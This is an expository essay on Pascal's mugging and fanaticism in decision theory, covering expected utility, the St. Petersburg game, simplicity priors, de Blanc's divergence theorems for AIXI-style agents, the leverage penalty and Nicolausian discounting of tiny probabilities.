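# Tiny probabilities and huge utilities in finite agents: rounding, infinitesimal credences, imprecise credences and fanaticism

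## Expected utility, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so a large enough value can make up for a low probability. An agent that follows the theory will therefore give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Many philosophers find this absurd. Some have tried to prevent it by changing how the agent represents small probabilities, either by rounding them to zero, making them infinitesimal, or replacing a single number with a range. Others put an upper limit on utility, and a few accept this result.

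### Credence, utility and expectation

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, normally a real number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent's purposes. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are conventional, as they are for temperature, but the ratios between differences in utility are not. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent maximises expected utility by picking an act for which this sum is highest.

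Hájek and Jackson illustrate the sum with a coin bet in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Heads pays $10, tails costs $1, and the agent values every dollar equally. Accepting is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5 and declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts.

Expected utility gives no extra weight to certainty. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for sure with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and another that has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000. Each gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so if utility is the number of lives saved, both are better than the sure rescue, even though the second has a 99.9% chance of saving nobody. The expectation stays at ten lives if the probability keeps falling and the number of people rises in proportion, as with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people.

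### The mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's up-arrow notation for repeated exponentiation. Two arrows give 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and four give a far larger number. Even if the victim thinks the threat wildly improbable, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by any nonzero probability that one could write out in digits still leaves an unimaginably large number. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he left the problem open.

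*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to repay Pascal a multiple of his wallet's contents tomorrow if he hands the wallet over now. Pascal puts the probability that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres far less credible than a promise of 100.

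The mugger gets round the answer by offering utility instead of money. He claims magical powers that can produce any finite amount of it. Pascal gives that claim a credence of one in a quadrillion, and gives one in 10 quadrillion to the claim that the man has the powers and will also deliver on any promise, however extravagant. He thereby concedes that making the promise larger does not make it less credible, and much of the later dispute is about whether he should have. Pascal counts utility in happy days, without any upper limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one such day. At his credence, a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

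In the standard version of Pascal's mugging, which uses Bostrom's figures, a mugger asks an agent to give up 1 unit of utility in return for a promised 10^18 units, and the agent has a credence of 10^-16 that the mugger will keep the promise.

| | Mugger keeps promise (credence 10^-16) | Mugger breaks promise (credence 1 − 10^-16) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10^18 − 1 | −1 | 99 |
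| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected return is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 for an outlay of 1, but an agent who pays will lose with probability 0.9999999999999999. With the payoff fixed at 10^18, a sceptic must cut the credence by a factor of 100, to 10^-18, just to reach the break-even point. If the credence then stays at 10^-18 whatever the mugger promises, the mugger can restore the original expected return by adding two zeros to the payoff.

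### Fanaticism and its neighbours

Fanaticism generalises the mugger's tactic. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it in terms close to these:

> For every probability ε > 0 and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

The definition of fanaticism quantifies over the prize V last, so V may depend on both the probability and the sure good, and no single finite prize has to work for every probability. An agent who maximises expected value prefers a 10^-16 chance of a prize to a sure 1 only if the prize is above 10^16, and prefers a 10^-100 chance to a sure billion only if the prize is above 10^109. Denying fanaticism means holding that for some sure good and some positive probability, no finite prize is large enough. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*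 (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses nearly the same thesis under the name "recklessness".

There is a negative form as well, which Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, sets beside the positive one. For every finite loss and every positive probability, some finite loss is so much larger that suffering the smaller one for certain is better than running that risk of the larger. Bostrom's mugger makes a promise and so exploits the positive form. Yudkowsky's makes a threat and exploits the negative. If paying 1 unit would remove a 10^-16 chance of losing 10^18, the comparison is between −1 and −100, and the agent pays. (What counts in a threat is the difference that payment makes to the probability of the harm. A mugger who is just as likely to kill people whether or not he gets the money has given no reason to hand it over.)

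Fanaticism is distinct from maximising expected utility and from having unbounded utilities, though the three are easily confused. Fanaticism is a claim about which prospects are better than others, whereas maximising expected utility is a way of combining probabilities with utilities, and unboundedness is a property of the utility function's range.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that an agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical if its utilities have no upper bound. For any payoff x and any probability p above zero, some finite payoff y has more than 1/p times the utility of x. Then p times the utility of y exceeds the utility of x, so the agent prefers a gamble that gives y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, to x for certain.

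The proof fails if utility is bounded. If no outcome is worth more than 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is worth at most 0.001, so a sure gain of 1 is better. The number of lives or happy days can still grow without limit, but the utility of each addition shrinks towards zero. For this reason, Wilkinson distinguishes expected value theory, which takes the expectation of moral value itself, from expected utility theory, which allows any increasing function of value, including a bounded one.

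Unbounded utilities alone do not make an agent fanatical, because the agent may follow a rule other than maximising expected value. For example, an agent that treats every probability below one in a million as zero can value lives without limit and still refuse the mugger. But rejecting the expected value rule does not guarantee that an agent avoids fanaticism, since Wilkinson derives fanaticism from weaker principles.

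An agent's decision in a single mugging case also doesn't show whether it is fanatical. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to the number of happy days up to 10^20, and then stops rising, is not fanatical but still pays in the standard case. Kosonen warns that an agent with a very high utility ceiling can still make choices that look fanatical. A fanatical agent may refuse to pay because its credence in the promise is 10^-30. Fanaticism concerns how an agent ranks prospects once the probabilities are fixed, whereas the mugging also depends on how the agent arrived at those probabilities.

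### Two older problems with infinity in them

Nicolas Bernoulli devised the St. Petersburg game in 1713; the name comes from the city whose academy published his cousin Daniel's discussion of it in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n units. The probability of that outcome is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome contributes exactly 1 to the expectation:

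(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum exceeds every finite number. A player whose utility equals the winnings should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though half of all games pay 2 and only one in 512 pays 1,024 or more. Daniel Bernoulli denied that utility equals winnings, arguing that each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. This helps when the prizes are in ducats, but if utility has no ceiling, the host can choose prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the paradox returns.

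Each possible outcome of the game is finite, so the game must have infinitely many of them for its expectation to be infinite. If the bank could pay no more than 10^18 units, the game would be worth only about 60. The mugging, by contrast, has only two outcomes and an expected gain of 99.

In Pascal's Wager, the prize itself is infinite. In Hájek and Jackson's version, an agent who gives God's existence some positive probability p chooses whether to wager for God. Wagering for God has infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Since p × ∞ = ∞ for any positive p, wagering has infinite expected utility however small p is. Unlike any of the finite prizes in fanaticism, this single prize outweighs every sure finite good at every positive probability. The difference matters less in practice. Hájek and Jackson observe that the Wager's human audience is finite, so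 there is a smallest positive credence in God among its members, and some very large finite utility would be enough to move them all.

The infinite prize also means that wagering for God outright has no higher expected utility than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, since ½ × ∞ is still ∞ on the usual arithmetic of infinity. The same is true of wagering only after winning a million-ticket lottery. Yudkowsky mentions another familiar reply, that for each god who rewards belief one can imagine a rival who punishes it, so the infinities arguably cancel.

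Neither reply works well against the mugging. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger is worth 49.5 units, less than the 99 from paying. Rival promises and threats have finite sizes and their own credences, so unless there is some symmetry between them, they will cancel exactly only by luck. When Pascal says in Bostrom's dialogue that he doubts the mathematics of infinity, the mugger can truthfully say that the offer involves no infinite values.

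### Known chances and doubts about the world

The chance that a fair coin lands heads fifty-three times in a row is about 1.1 × 10^-16. Suppose a bank that is certain to pay offers 10^18 units on that event, for a stake of 1. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the standard mugging, but here the agent knows the chance. It is sure of the coin, the rules and the payment, and is unsure only how the tosses will fall. Pascal's 10^-16 instead reflects his doubt about what sort of world he lives in, and whether it contains anyone with the powers the mugger claims. He has no mechanism from which to calculate the figure, and he names it because the mugger presses him for one.

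Wilkinson's main example also involves doubt of this sort. In his Dyson's Wager, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research has some minute probability of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The probability is so small partly because the physics is uncertain. In expected value theory, this uncertainty counts just like the chance of a run of heads. Beckstead and Thomas use the word "chance" throughout for convenience, but they lean towards the view that the relevant probabilities are strictly epistemic, meaning that they depend on evidence and reasonable belief.

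Outside the expected utility calculation, the two cases differ. The chance of fifty-three heads stays the same however much the bank offers, but a credence in a promise may reasonably fall as the promise grows, as Pascal's did when the offer reached 20,000 livres. Repetition also affects them differently. A million independent runs of fifty-three tosses would raise the chance of at least one win to about 10^-10. A million promises from the same mugger all depend on powers in which Pascal has a credence of 10^-15, so before he sees how any of them turns out, his credence that at least one will come true cannot exceed 10^-15. If one did come true, he would become much more confident in the rest, whereas a run of heads from a coin known to be fair is no evidence about the next run.

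Exactly known chances are an idealisation. Someone with a credence of one in a billion that the coin has two heads should have a credence of about one in a billion in fifty-three heads in a row, which is about nine million times the probability for a fair coin. When chances are this small, a slight doubt about the model can outweigh the chances calculated within it. The idealised case is still useful because a remedy that corrects an agent's credences may solve the problem of the mugger but not that of the bank's offer.

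### Finite agents

A finite agent has limited memory, evidence and computing time. Limited memory restricts which numbers it can store. In the 64-bit format that computers commonly use for real numbers, the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10^-324 and the largest finite one is about 1.8 × 10^308. Limited evidence becomes a problem at much larger probabilities. An agent that made one observation every second for a century would collect about 3.2 billion observations, but it would need about three million times as many to expect one instance of an event with a frequency of 10^-16. It can arrive at so small a probability only by relying on a theory, which may be wrong.

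Time matters because the agent has to act before it has examined every hypothesis that bears on its choice. Yudkowsky posed his problem for a machine in this position, running a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The machine could never write out 3↑↑↑↑3 in digits, but this six-character notation lets it represent the hypothesis that so many lives are at stake.

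## Why payoffs can grow faster than a finite agent's probabilities shrink

### Number formats and short names

The 64-bit number format accidentally protects an agent from some muggings, but not in a useful way. Positive numbers far enough below 5 × 10^-324 turn into zero, and numbers above about 1.8 × 10^308 turn into infinity. Zero times infinity is undefined, which the machine records as "not a number". Suppose a mugger asks for 1 unit, and the agent's credence in his promise is 10^-330. If he promises 10^320 units, the expected return is 10^-10 units, so the agent should refuse. If he promises 10^340, the expected return is 10 billion units, so the agent should pay. The machine computes zero times infinity in both cases. Any test of whether "not a number" is greater or less than another number returns false, so the agent's choice depends on whether its programmer wrote "pay if paying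 is better" or "refuse if refusing is better".

The 10^-16 and 10^18 of the standard mugging are well within the format's range, but limited precision can still turn a small credence into zero. The numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10^-16 apart, so 1 − 10^-17 rounds to exactly 1. If an agent stores only its credence that the mugger will break his promise, and subtracts this from 1 to get its credence that he will keep it, a credence of 10^-17 in the promise comes out as zero. An agent that stores 10^-17 directly avoids this problem.

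Storing logarithms lets the agent represent much larger payoffs and much smaller credences. Multiplication becomes addition, so the promise of 10^340 at a credence of 10^-330 gives −330 + 340 = 10, the logarithm of the correct expected return, 10^10. The largest number the agent can store this way is about 10^(1.8 × 10^308), well above a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). But 3↑↑5 is 3 raised to the power 3↑↑4, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, so even the logarithm of 3↑↑5 is too large for the format. Rounding can also erase the effect of the credence at much smaller payoffs. Near 10^100, neighbouring numbers in the format are about 2 × 10^84 apart, so subtracting 16 from 10^100 leaves 10^100. The agent therefore records the same expected return for a googolplex units at a credence of 10^-16 as for a googolplex units for certain.

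An agent can also store a name for a number, such as 3↑↑↑3, instead of its digits. Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 post that writing this number in base 10 would take far more material than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe.

An agent with m bits of memory can name at most 2^m different numbers in any one notation, because its memory has only 2^m possible states. There is therefore a largest number it can name in that notation. The mugger can get past this limit by introducing a notation that names a larger number in fewer characters. In the most general notation, the name of a number is a program that prints it. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish, so an agent using this notation will sometimes be unable to find out whether a name refers to a number.

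### Simplicity priors

A format that can hold huge payoffs does no harm if the agent's credences in them are small enough. An agent's prior is its credence in a hypothesis before considering the evidence. A simplicity prior gives about 2^-K to a hypothesis if the shortest computer program that fully describes it is K bits long. Solomonoff induction uses a prior of this kind.

As Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million. To bring it to roughly even odds, the agent needs evidence that is 1,048,576 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio this large can be easy to get. Anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and notes the results has seen evidence that strong for a sequence that had about a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

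The penalty for complexity is enough to offset a mugger's promise to save a googol (10^100) lives. His story is short in English, but a full description would have to include the laws of the universe he comes from and the state of mind that leads him to make the offer. If that description takes more than 332 bits, its prior is below about 10^-100, and paying him saves less than about one life in expectation. The penalty may also be enough in the standard mugging. A credence of 10^-16 corresponds to about 53 bits. Yudkowsky would give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10^-18, the break-even point for the deal, which corresponds to about 60 bits.

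To offset a googolplex, however, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long, yet a program that computes a googolplex is hardly longer than one that computes a googol. For illustration, the table below uses a mugger's story that takes 400 bits when he promises 3↑3 lives and 8 more bits for each extra arrow.

| Lives promised | Length of hypothesis | Prior | Prior × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
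| 3↑3 = 27 | 400 bits | 4 × 10^-121 | 10^-119 |
| 3↑↑3 ≈ 7.6 × 10^12 | 408 bits | 1.5 × 10^-123 | 1.2 × 10^-110 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 416 bits | 6 × 10^-126 | still a tower of trillions of exponents |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 424 bits | 2 × 10^-128 | vastly larger again |

Each additional arrow divides the prior by 256. From the second row to the third, the expected number of lives rises from almost zero to a number too large to write out in any physical memory.

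A steeper penalty would not help if a program can compute it. Let f be any increasing computable function, and suppose a K-bit hypothesis is harmless if its payoff is below f(K). With a prior of 2^-K, for example, f(K) = 2^K would keep probability times payoff below 1. Now take a program that contains the instructions for f and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, and that describes a payoff of f(1,000,000). If the whole program is 5,000 bits long, its payoff would have to be below f(5,000) to be harmless, but f(1,000,000) is larger. If the instructions for f are longer than a million bits, the program can use a larger input, such as a googol.

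Program length doesn't measure how much time or memory a program needs to run. In 2007 Yudkowsky considered penalising these as well. He called this a hack that would solve the problem, but doubted that explanations are less likely to be true because they take a lot of computation. An agent with such a prior might have to suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to simulate.

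### De Blanc's theorems

An agent that uses a simplicity prior to predict what it will see next adds up the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. This sum converges because no hypothesis can predict anything with a probability above 1. Payoffs have no such upper limit, and Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the corresponding sum for expected utility does not converge.

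In his setting, the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent acts by choosing an input, and the outcome is the function's output. The agent has already tested some finite set of inputs and knows what they gave. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that gives an output for every input and agrees with the results so far. They may include other functions too.
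- Each of these computable functions has a positive probability, and there is a computable positive floor under the probabilities. That is, given a function's number on a list of all programs, some program can print a positive fraction no greater than that function's probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility of an outcome, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as the absolute value of some computable function that has no upper bound.
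- The agent is considering an input k that it has not yet tested.

The expected utility of choosing k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f. Under these conditions, infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1.

The proof relies on a function B that is greater than any given computable function F at infinitely many points. With all programs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, B(x) is the largest output that any program numbered x or lower gives on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose B(x) were greater than F(x) for only finitely many x. Then adding a large enough constant to F would give a computable function F* that is greater than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so for some n, program n prints F*(n) on every input. But B(n) is at least as large as whatever program n prints on k, so B(n) ≥ F*(n), which contradicts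 F* being greater than B everywhere.

De Blanc then constructs hypotheses whose payoffs grow at least as fast as B. For every j, some program numbered j or lower prints B(j) on input k. He wraps this program inside another. On the tested inputs, the new program gives the known results. On any other input, it runs the old program to get B(j), searches for an outcome with a utility of at least B(j) in size, and prints that outcome. The third condition ensures that the search succeeds. Since the new program agrees with everything the agent has observed, it is among the agent's hypotheses.

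The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot fall fast enough to make up for their payoffs. A program can carry out the wrapping, and by the second condition it can also compute a positive floor under the probability of each wrapped hypothesis. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/floor for the wrapped versions of programs 0 to j, rounded up to a whole number. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j) and a utility of at least B(j) in size, so:

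probability × |utility| ≥ B(j) / q(j) ≥ 1

B grows without limit, so no single hypothesis can play this role for infinitely many j. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so it cannot converge, because the terms of a convergent sum shrink towards zero.

With a prior of this kind, a computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. More evidence does not help, because the proof works for any finite number of tested inputs. The agent also cannot compare two untested inputs by cancelling their common terms. A small change to the wrapping gives hypotheses that pay out hugely on k and give the outcome 0 on every other untested input, so the differences between the two acts do not shrink to zero either.

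De Blanc extended the result to repeated interaction in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose between policies, works in this setting. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives a perception, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The prior again gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound.

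The condition on utility is now that it is "computably unbounded" from above. A program can compute, from the beginning of a sequence, a lower bound on utility that holds however the sequence continues, and there is no limit to how high these bounds can be. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if utility is computably unbounded in both directions. Past observations do not help here either, because every environment in the proof was certain to produce what the agent has seen, so updating on the evidence cannot lower the probability of any of these environments.

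De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. First, the utility function could depend on something other than perceptions. He regards his assumption that it depends only on perceptions as perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without it, the theorem does not apply, but the expectation may still not exist. Second, utility could be uncomputable. If the agent valued a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but, he says, every policy would have a finite expected utility. A finite agent could not calculate such utilities in general. Third, the agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Fourth, and most simply, it could use a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence.

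### An agent with a finite list of hypotheses

A finite agent can examine only finitely many hypotheses before it acts, so its expected utility is a sum of finitely many finite terms, which always exists. De Blanc's theorems therefore do not apply to it directly, but the largest term can still determine which action has the highest expected utility.

In the standard mugging, paying has an expected utility of 99. Suppose the agent then thinks of a hypothesis on which someone will reward it with 10^40 units of utility for refusing. If its credence in this is 10^-30, refusing has an expected utility of 10^10, and the agent keeps its money. It then thinks of another hypothesis, with a credence of 10^-50, on which paying brings 10^70 units. Paying now has an expected utility of 10^20. Each new hypothesis is far less likely than the one before but still reverses the decision, so what the agent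 does depends on when it stops thinking.

Limiting the length of the hypotheses an agent considers does not remove the problem. An agent that considers every hypothesis of up to 424 bits will act on the largest payoffs described in 424 bits, and raising the limit to 432 bits may change which hypothesis determines its choices. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that scenarios in which the agent's slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people would dominate all its decisions, until even less probable scenarios involving 3↑↑5 people dominated them instead.

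Leaving out improbable hypotheses affects an agent's predictions much less than it can affect its expected utilities. If the hypotheses the agent has examined account for 99.9% of its prior, the rest can change its predicted probabilities by at most 0.001 before it updates on evidence, and more computing time brings those probabilities steadily closer to the ideal ones. With unbounded utilities, the remaining 0.1% can change an expected utility by any amount, so thinking for longer need not bring the agent any closer to the right answer. Under the conditions of de Blanc's theorems, there is no finite expected utility for it to approach.

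The agent cannot count on rival promises and threats to cancel, and the mugger's words make an exact balance even less likely because they are evidence. Even if the agent initially gave exactly equal credence to saving and killing 3↑↑↑3 people, an offer to save them would not have exactly the same probability under both hypotheses.

### The leverage penalty

In response to Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested making the prior depend on the size of the payoff. Very few people can ever determine the fate of a vast number of others, so an agent should think it very unlikely that it is one of them. Yudkowsky calls this adjustment a leverage penalty. It makes the prior probability of being able to affect N people shrink at least as fast as 1/N. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the writer Gwern, discusses Hanson's suggestion.

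His version of the argument relies on counting positions. Suppose someone is "solely responsible" for an event only if the causal chain runs through at most ten people's decisions, so that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. Suppose also that a decision settles a person's fate only if that person's life contains at most ten decisions of that importance. An agent picked at random from everyone who ever exists then has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. The 100 depends on the definitions, and 1/N is simpler to work with.

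Whether the mugger can succeed by promising more depends on how fast the agent's prior shrinks as the promised payoff N grows. If the prior falls more slowly than 1/N, say as 1/√N, the expected payoff grows as √N, and a large enough promise always succeeds. If it falls as 1/N, the expected payoff is 1 whatever the mugger promises. If it falls as 1/N², the expected payoff is 1/N, so larger promises make the deal worse. In the standard mugging, a prior of 1/N would reduce the agent's credence to 10^-18, so paying 1 unit would bring an expected return of exactly 1.

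Gwern's essay favors the 1/N rate and argues that it would keep an agent consistent when the mugger splits one large request into many small ones. A mugger who wants $20 could ask for a penny 2,000 times, each time promising 1/2,000 as much. With a faster-shrinking prior, the agent might accept each small deal and reject the large one, although the totals are the same. But a 1/N prior has the same defect, because it makes every promise worth one life in expectation. An agent that values a life at a dollar would accept all 2,000 penny deals and refuse the single $20 deal.

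Yudkowsky has a similar case, in which the agent turns down an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for $5 and instead offers a penny to save one five-hundredth as many. If the prior probability of saving N lives is 1/N, both deals save one life in expectation, but the second costs only a penny. The expected utility sum also fails to converge if this prior holds for every N, because its terms are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St. Petersburg game.

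For these reasons, Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. A K-bit hypothesis on which the agent can affect N people gets a prior of about 2^-K × 1/N, and so contributes about 2^-K to the expected number of lives. These contributions have a finite sum. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem because the combined prior breaks the theorem's second condition. K-bit programs can describe payoffs that grow faster than any computable function of K, so dividing by those payoffs leaves the probabilities with no computable positive lower bound. But to apply the penalty to an arbitrary program, a finite agent has to work out how large a payoff the program describes, and no procedure can do that in every case.

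### Strong evidence and Pascal's Muggle

The leverage penalty concerns the agent's credence before it sees any evidence. Suppose it then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. The prior odds that the mugger can save N people are 1 to N − 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies them by L, giving odds of L to N − 1. The agent's new credence is therefore:

L / (L + N − 1)

If N is much larger than L, the credence is very close to L/N. The expected number of lives saved is N times the credence, so it is very close to L however many lives are promised. The table gives the results for evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion.

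| Lives promised (N) | Credence before | Credence after | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-3 | 0.999999 | about 1,000 |
| 10^9 | 10^-9 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^8 |
| 10^18 | 10^-18 | 10^-9 | about 10^9 |
| Googolplex | 1/googolplex | 10^9/googolplex | about 10^9 |

The bottom row contains two problems. One is that the agent's credence stays near zero whatever it sees. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives for five dollars and, when the victim refuses, opens a gap in the sky edged with blue fire. Other people in the street see it and scream. The victim accepts that the man has extraordinary powers, but still rejects the claim about a googolplex lives. To overcome the prior he would need about a googol bits of evidence, and no human brain could take in that much. Yudkowsky puts the largest likelihood ratio that a century of sensory experience could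 provide at 10^(10^26), and calls even that absurdly generous. He names this victim Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. (The post's subtitle speaks of "infinitesimal priors", but one over a googolplex is an ordinary real number, not an infinitesimal in the strict sense.)

The same rule affects ordinary science. In a second story, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the astronomical data on dark energy. Her colleague works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could then affect a googolplex others by preventing or failing to prevent a catastrophe. The colleague concludes that the equations must be false, however well they fit the data.

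The other problem is that the agent still pays, because it expects to save a billion lives for five dollars even though it is almost certain that the mugger is lying. Much weaker evidence would also make it pay. In the standard mugging, an agent with a 1/N prior breaks even with no evidence, so any evidence with a likelihood ratio noticeably above 1 is enough. A moderately good conjuring trick could therefore persuade it to pay, although a larger promise alone could not.

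The penalty is much less troublesome for payoffs the size of the known universe. Gwern objects in an essay that it would make humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming one in hundreds of billions or less, since any solution would affect all future generations. Yudkowsky replies that evidence can easily overcome a prior of that size. He supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of all of it depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far. With up to ten decisive occasions for each fate, the prior probability of being in such a position is about 10^12/10^80, or 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The experience of living on Earth in a biological body provides that much evidence if only about 10^11 of those 10^80 centuries contain anything like it.

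That answer depends on taking the evidence at face value, and it fails for numbers like 3↑↑↑3. In a universe with that many people, those who hallucinate a powerful mugger would vastly outnumber those who meet one. On this view, the agent's near-zero credence is correct because almost everyone with its experiences is deluded.

Yudkowsky finds the result less stupid than ignoring the sky, since the agent at least responds in proportion to the evidence. But he is uneasy about someone who pays while giving the promise a credence of 10^9/3↑↑↑3. He says he would revise the prior instead. Someone with well-calibrated credences should almost never give a specific claim a prior of 10^-100 and then meet evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour. When this happens, the prior was probably wrong or the evidence is weaker than it looks, so mechanically updating to 10^-90 would be a mistake.

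He accepts that this is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards, but defends it on the grounds that agents have limited computing power. Someone who has not worked out all the consequences of a set of axioms may reasonably give a theorem a credence of 50%. A lemma that makes the proof obvious can then raise that credence to over 90%, although the theorem followed from the axioms all along. Similarly, an agent that sees a gap in the sky may realize that it set its prior wrongly.

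The mugger argues that if a gap in the sky would persuade the agent, and that evidence has a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26), then the agent must already have a credence of at least about 10^-(10^26) in his story. He says this credence, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, is more than enough to justify paying now. Yudkowsky replies that the mugger has to show the evidence and cannot just ask the agent to imagine it. An agent will certainly be wrong about some of its tiny credences, but it cannot raise all of them to allow for this, because they would then add up to more than 1.

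Yudkowsky concedes that this part of the proposal is underspecified. He doesn't say what the agent's credence should be after it abandons its prior, which is an important gap. If the new credence is one in a million, with no leverage penalty, paying is worth 3↑↑↑3 divided by a million, and the agent should give the mugger everything it has. In his version of the story, he hands over the five dollars and asks if he can pay another twenty for some further requests. He first called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

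Some later replies try to avoid the penalty by considering the effects of a policy of paying. If people pay on the strength of a story, others will have a reason to tell such stories. This worry largely disappears once the mugger has opened the sky, since anyone who can do that has easier ways of getting five dollars. An agent might therefore refuse before the display and pay after it, without having a credence as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. But false muggers take only a few dollars each. If the agent has a credence of even 10^-100 that paying would save 3↑↑↑3 lives, its expected utility calculation will favour paying despite those losses, unless it has some further reason to leave that possibility out.

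Hanson's argument also counts only people, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises extra happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting the elements of a causal network instead. This might cover a very long life, since few of its moments could determine all the others, but it is harder to see how it would cover a single moment of pleasure 10^18 times as intense as usual. Both versions also assume finite numbers. If there are infinitely many people, every one of them could be in a position to affect N others, as Gwern's essay points out.

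Critics also object to the penalty because a prior should reflect what the world is like, and an agent's wish to avoid being mugged is not evidence about the world. Hanson tries to justify the penalty on independent grounds with his counting argument. Yudkowsky agrees that a penalty on probabilities should correspond to something real, and tentatively suggests a multiverse in which each universe has a weight of 2^-K, divided among its N elements. He says he is confused about what this weight would be. Those who reject the penalty often conclude that the utility function should change instead.

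The leverage penalty can only lower credences that depend on the agent's prior, so an agent with the penalty and unbounded utilities will still stake 1 unit on the bank's offer of 10^18 for fifty-three heads in a row.

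## Rounding very small probabilities down to zero

An agent that rounds down treats every probability below some threshold as zero when it decides what to do. This protects it from the bank as well as the mugger. If the threshold is one in a trillion, the agent ignores both its credence of 10^-16 in the mugger's promise and the 1.1 × 10^-16 chance of fifty-three heads in a row. It then treats either offer as a certain loss of 1 unit, however large the prize.

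Rounding down changes the agent's decisions but not its beliefs, because the agent keeps the credence of 10^-16 in memory and only leaves it out of the calculation. Bayes' theorem can never raise a credence of exactly zero, so an agent that stored zero would refuse the mugger whatever evidence it saw. Suppose instead that the agent has stored 10^-16 and the mugger produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion. The credence rises to about 10^-7, which is above the threshold, and the agent pays.

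### Bernoulli, Smith and Monton

Nicolas Bernoulli suggested rounding down in 1714 as an answer to his own St. Petersburg game. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes the thresholds that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man will die within 24 hours, because he thought reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37.

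Smith and Monton are the main recent defenders of rounding very small probabilities down to zero. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) argues that a rational agent may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Monton (2019), who named the practice Nicolausian discounting, argues that a rational agent ought to ignore them.

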